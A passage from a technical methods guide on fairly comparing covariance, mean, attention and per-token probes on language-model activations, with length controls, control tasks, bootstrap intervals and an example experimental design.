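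Neither kind of subsampling removes length information from the activations. *LARFT* (2026) could predict the length of a response from the hidden state of its last token, even in shallow layers. From about layer 10, it could also predict length from the first generated token. The length-only baseline should therefore use the original lengths, even if every probe receives 20 tokens.

Another test uses data that reverses the relationship between length and label. If a probe's AUROC falls well below 0.5 when the longer class becomes the shorter one, the probe has probably learned length. In some experiments, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* keeps class proportions fixed and changes only how strongly the shortcut is associated with the label.

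### Separate the covariance from the mean

The uncentred second moment S is the centred covariance C plus mm', so a probe on S may beat a linear probe on the mean m entirely because of mm'. Comparing five sets of features, here for a fixed projection to 64 dimensions, shows where the gain comes from:

| Features | Numbers | Information available to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64 | Average activation |
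| Outer product of the mean, mm' | 2,080 | Products of average activations |
| Variances | 64 | How much each coordinate varies within the text |
| Centred covariance | 2,080 | Variances and how coordinates vary together |
| Mean and centred covariance | 2,144 | Both |

If mm' does as well as S, the probe needed only a nonlinear function of the mean, not the variation within the text. If the variances do as well as C, the covariances between coordinates add little. The comparison between the first and last rows matters most for the claim that second-order information adds to the mean.

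Limiting the probe to variances restricts the information it can use only if the projection is fixed, because a learned projection can rotate the coordinates so that the variances contain information that was in the off-diagonal entries. Principal components from the training texts are a reasonable fixed choice.

Adding 2,080 noisy covariance features can also make a probe worse, even when the covariance contains useful information. A control for this pairs each text's mean with the covariance of another, randomly chosen text of the same length. The control probe has as many features as the real one, but its covariances are uninformative. If the real probe does better than the control, the covariance contains useful information, even if both do worse than a probe on the mean alone. The mean and the covariance should also have separate weight penalties, since a single penalty strong enough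 for 2,080 covariance features may be too strong for the mean.

### Give every probe the same chance

Sarfati and colleagues write their mean, attention and covariance probes each as a pooling rule followed by a linear readout. This is a good template because only the pooling rule varies. All probes should use the same tokens, layers, training texts and preprocessing, and each should train with its own pooling rule. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found directions using the last token and then scored every token with them. Max pooling did worse than the last token in every case, but as the paper notes, this shows only that these directions transfer poorly, since none of its probes learned directions from all the tokens.

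Using the same optimiser for every probe may not be fair either. EleutherAI, a research group, compared mean probes with attention probes on several text classification datasets. An attention probe with eight heads always beat mean probes trained with AdamW. Mean probes trained with L-BFGS did better, and the attention probe beat most but not all of them. A study that used only AdamW would have overestimated the benefit of attention.

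Every probe should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the range of settings should be wide enough for the best one to lie inside it. If the best setting is at the edge, the search should be rerun with a wider range for every probe. In the search by Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, the highest learning rate tried was the best for all four kinds of probe. The penalty should be tuned again at each training-set size, because the best penalty for 5,000 texts is usually too weak for 500.

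Parameter count alone is a poor measure of capacity. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a separate two-layer network for each of the six layers. One of these networks has about a third as many parameters as their covariance probe, but all six together have about twice as many. Capacity also depends on the rank of the weight matrix, the penalty, the number of tokens and layers, and how easily the probe fits random labels, so a comparison should report these along with the parameter count.

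### Add control tasks and a per-token network

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

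On ELMo, a language model that predates current transformers, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task came with far more memorisation. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy to 80.6% and barely changed real accuracy. These older scores show why a small gain from a more flexible probe needs checking.

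A covariance probe usually predicts one label per text, so the control task has to change. If every text gets an independent random label, no probe should beat chance on new texts. Above-chance accuracy there can reveal leaks between training and test data, and the fit to the training labels gives a rough measure of the probe's capacity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels of whole sequences and trained control probes with the same capacity and training budget as the real ones. The control probes' accuracy stayed at the baseline.

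A second control can measure how much a probe relies on text length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two controls of this kind for position in a chain of reasoning. One gave all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but broke the link to individual questions. All 50 real probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. For covariance probes, we can use narrow ranges of text length in place of positions.

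Selectivity shouldn't decide which probe is best. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random tags for words can form a fairly trivial task, for which the ideal model is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the underlying model had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Reporting the real and control scores separately is better.

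The comparison also needs a nonlinear probe that scores each token separately and then averages. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write this as

score = (1/T) Σₜ f(xₜ)

where f is a small neural network. A linear probe on S has the same form with f(x) = x'Ax, so both kinds of probe can respond to features that are active on the same token. If the network does as well as the covariance probe, the result supports nonlinear scoring of tokens but not covariance pooling in particular. If the covariance probe does better with few labels, its quadratic form may be a useful restriction. The network has to come before the average, because a network applied to the mean can't recover the variation within a text and, as in the null example, can detect length.

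As Hara and colleagues note, covariance is also only the lowest-order statistic that the mean leaves out. If the network succeeds where the covariance fails, the label may depend on something beyond second-order statistics.

### Vary the number of tokens and labels

You can't tell from a single score why a covariance probe failed to beat the mean. It helps to plot the gap in score between the mean alone and the mean with the centred covariance, once against the number of tokens T and once against the number of labelled texts n. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* found that mean pooling also improves with more tokens, so a covariance probe that improves with T may be improving no faster than the mean.

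| Pattern | Likely explanation of a null result |
|---|---|
| The gap is near zero for small T and grows with T | The covariance estimates were too noisy |
| The gap is near zero for small n and grows with n | There were too few labels |
| The gap stays near zero as both grow, and the pipeline detects a planted signal | The activations contain little second-order information that this probe can use |

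The curve in T is best measured on random subsets of tokens from the same stretch of each text, with the same texts and labels throughout, because lengthening the stretch would add new content as well as more tokens. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) cut texts to between 30 and 150 words to test detectors of machine-written text. Its spectral detector was weak at 30 words, which the paper attributes to short texts containing too few of the rare events the detector measures. Cutting texts is a suitable way to test how much text a detector needs, but it can't separate the effect of noisy estimates from that of missing content.

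If several random subsets come from each text, it is better to compute the AUROC for each draw and then average the AUROCs. Averaging the scores first would let the probe use more than T tokens.

Different pooling rules can also respond differently to length. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov et al., 2025) bounds how strongly small input changes affect a pooled output. For a sequence of T tokens, average pooling contributes a factor of 1/√T to the bound, sum pooling √T, and last-token pooling 1. The bounds share another factor that grows with T, so they don't predict accuracy, but they give a reason not to assume that a ranking at 500 tokens holds at 20.

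Practical comparisons should also test lengths outside the training range. In the cyber-misuse tests of Kramár and colleagues, a linear mean probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks when trained on short prompts, but only 1.3% when trained on long prompts. Covariance pooling may similarly dilute a brief attack within a long prompt.

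The curve of probe performance against training set size n should use the same test texts throughout, with smaller training sets drawn from the same mix of sources. Hollinsworth and colleagues take equal numbers from each of their 28 task families and average over several draws. If a covariance probe scores almost perfectly on the training set but poorly on the test texts, it probably has too few labels. If it scores poorly on both, the penalty may be too strong.

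Planting a known signal in the activations shows what the pipeline can detect. In a random half of the texts, multiplying each activation's deviation from the text's mean by √1.5 along one direction raises the variance there by 50% and leaves the mean unchanged. With independent Gaussian tokens, a probe given the direction would distinguish the altered texts from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.67 with 5 tokens per text, 0.81 with 20, 0.90 with 40 and 0.96 with 80. If a probe trained on this task stays at 0.5 with 80 tokens, its failure to predict the real label is weak evidence that the information is absent.

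### Repeat training and resample by source

A neural probe's performance depends on its random initial weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this lowered test loss by only 0.008 on average, while the median test loss was 0.064 for the linear mean probe and 0.025 for the best type. But results could vary substantially between individual seeds, so it would be unfair to give one type of probe 100 seeds and another a single seed.

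The choice of test texts also adds uncertainty. A bootstrap can estimate it by drawing many new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and recalculating the result for each. If several texts come from the same question, document or conversation, the bootstrap should draw whole sources, because treating related texts as independent makes the interval too narrow. Kramár and colleagues resample seeds in their statistical comparison of probe types, so it shows whether a difference survives retraining but not whether it would hold for new texts.

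A probe comparison should score both probes on the same resampled texts and compute a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. A study that makes many comparisons should correct for them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* made 18 comparisons of pooling rules. Mean pooling beat the last token for sentiment in all three models, by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of these differences was significant after correction.

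### Reporting checklist

A reader should be able to find the following in the paper or its code:

- The claim, and the smallest difference that would matter.
- The distribution of text lengths in each class, and the score of a length-only baseline.
- The layers and token positions, including any tokens dropped or rescaled.
- Whether the second moment is centred, on which mean, and whether the divisor is T or T − 1.
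- The projection, its width, and the texts used to fit it.
- Any shrinkage, matrix root or logarithm, and the result of the null test with unequal lengths.
- Scores for the mean, the variances, the centred covariance, and the mean and covariance together.
- Scores for the per-token network and the control tasks.
- The number of tuning attempts for each probe, and whether any best setting lay at the edge of its range.
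- Parameter counts, with what they include.
- Curves in T and n, and the result with a planted signal.
- The number of seeds, the unit of resampling, and an interval for each difference.

### An example design at width 4,096

Suppose we want to know whether the centred covariance helps predict if a model's answer is correct. We have 5,600 labelled answers, with 40 tokens per answer, and the smallest gain we want to detect is 0.02 in AUROC.

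The comparison should use 8,000 answers, two for each of 4,000 questions. Every answer should have at least 90 tokens, and each 20-token range of lengths should contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The split should be by question, with 2,800 questions for training, 400 for validation and 800 for testing, and each part should have as many correct answers as incorrect ones.

The comparison uses activations from three layers at tokens 11 to 90 of each answer, which excludes the start token. It subtracts the training mean, caps each activation's norm at the 95th percentile of the training set, and then projects to 64 principal components, fitted separately at each layer on the training answers without their labels. The main comparison computes C from 40 random tokens per answer, with divisor T − 1 and no shrinkage or matrix root.

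| Probe | Parameters per layer |
|---|---|
| Mean | 65 |
| Variances | 65 |
| Outer product of the mean | 2,081 |
| Centred covariance | 2,081 |
| Mean and centred covariance | 2,145 |
| Per-token network with 32 hidden units, then averaging | 2,113 |
| Mean at full width | 4,097 |

All the probes except the network are logistic regressions on features standardised with training statistics. The probe on the full-width mean is included to show whether the projection discarded useful first-order information. Each probe is trained with 49 settings per layer. The joint probe uses a 7 by 7 grid that pairs a penalty on the mean with a penalty on the covariance. The network uses a 7 by 7 grid of learning rates and weight decays, and each of the other probes uses 49 penalty values. The setting and layer with the lowest validation loss are used for each probe. If the best setting is at the edge of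 its range, every range is extended and the search is repeated.

The curve in T uses 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens with all the training answers. The curve in n uses 350, 700, 1,400, 2,800 and 5,600 answers with 40 tokens each. Each point below 80 tokens is repeated with ten random token draws, and each point below 5,600 answers with ten random training subsets. At every point, the network is trained with ten seeds and the reported result is the average over seeds. The length-only baseline, the random-label controls and the planted signal use the same splits. The planted signal alters the tenth principal component.

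The interval can be calculated from 2,000 bootstrap samples of the 800 test questions. With an AUROC near 0.75, two independent answers per question and a correlation of 0.8 between the two probes' errors, the 95% interval for the gain would be about ±0.015. A true gain of 0.02 would then be significant about three quarters of the time.

The result supports the claim if the interval for the gain from adding the covariance to the mean is entirely above zero. It is evidence against a useful gain at this n and T if the interval is entirely below 0.02 and the pipeline detects the planted signal. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the two curves show whether to collect longer answers or more labels.
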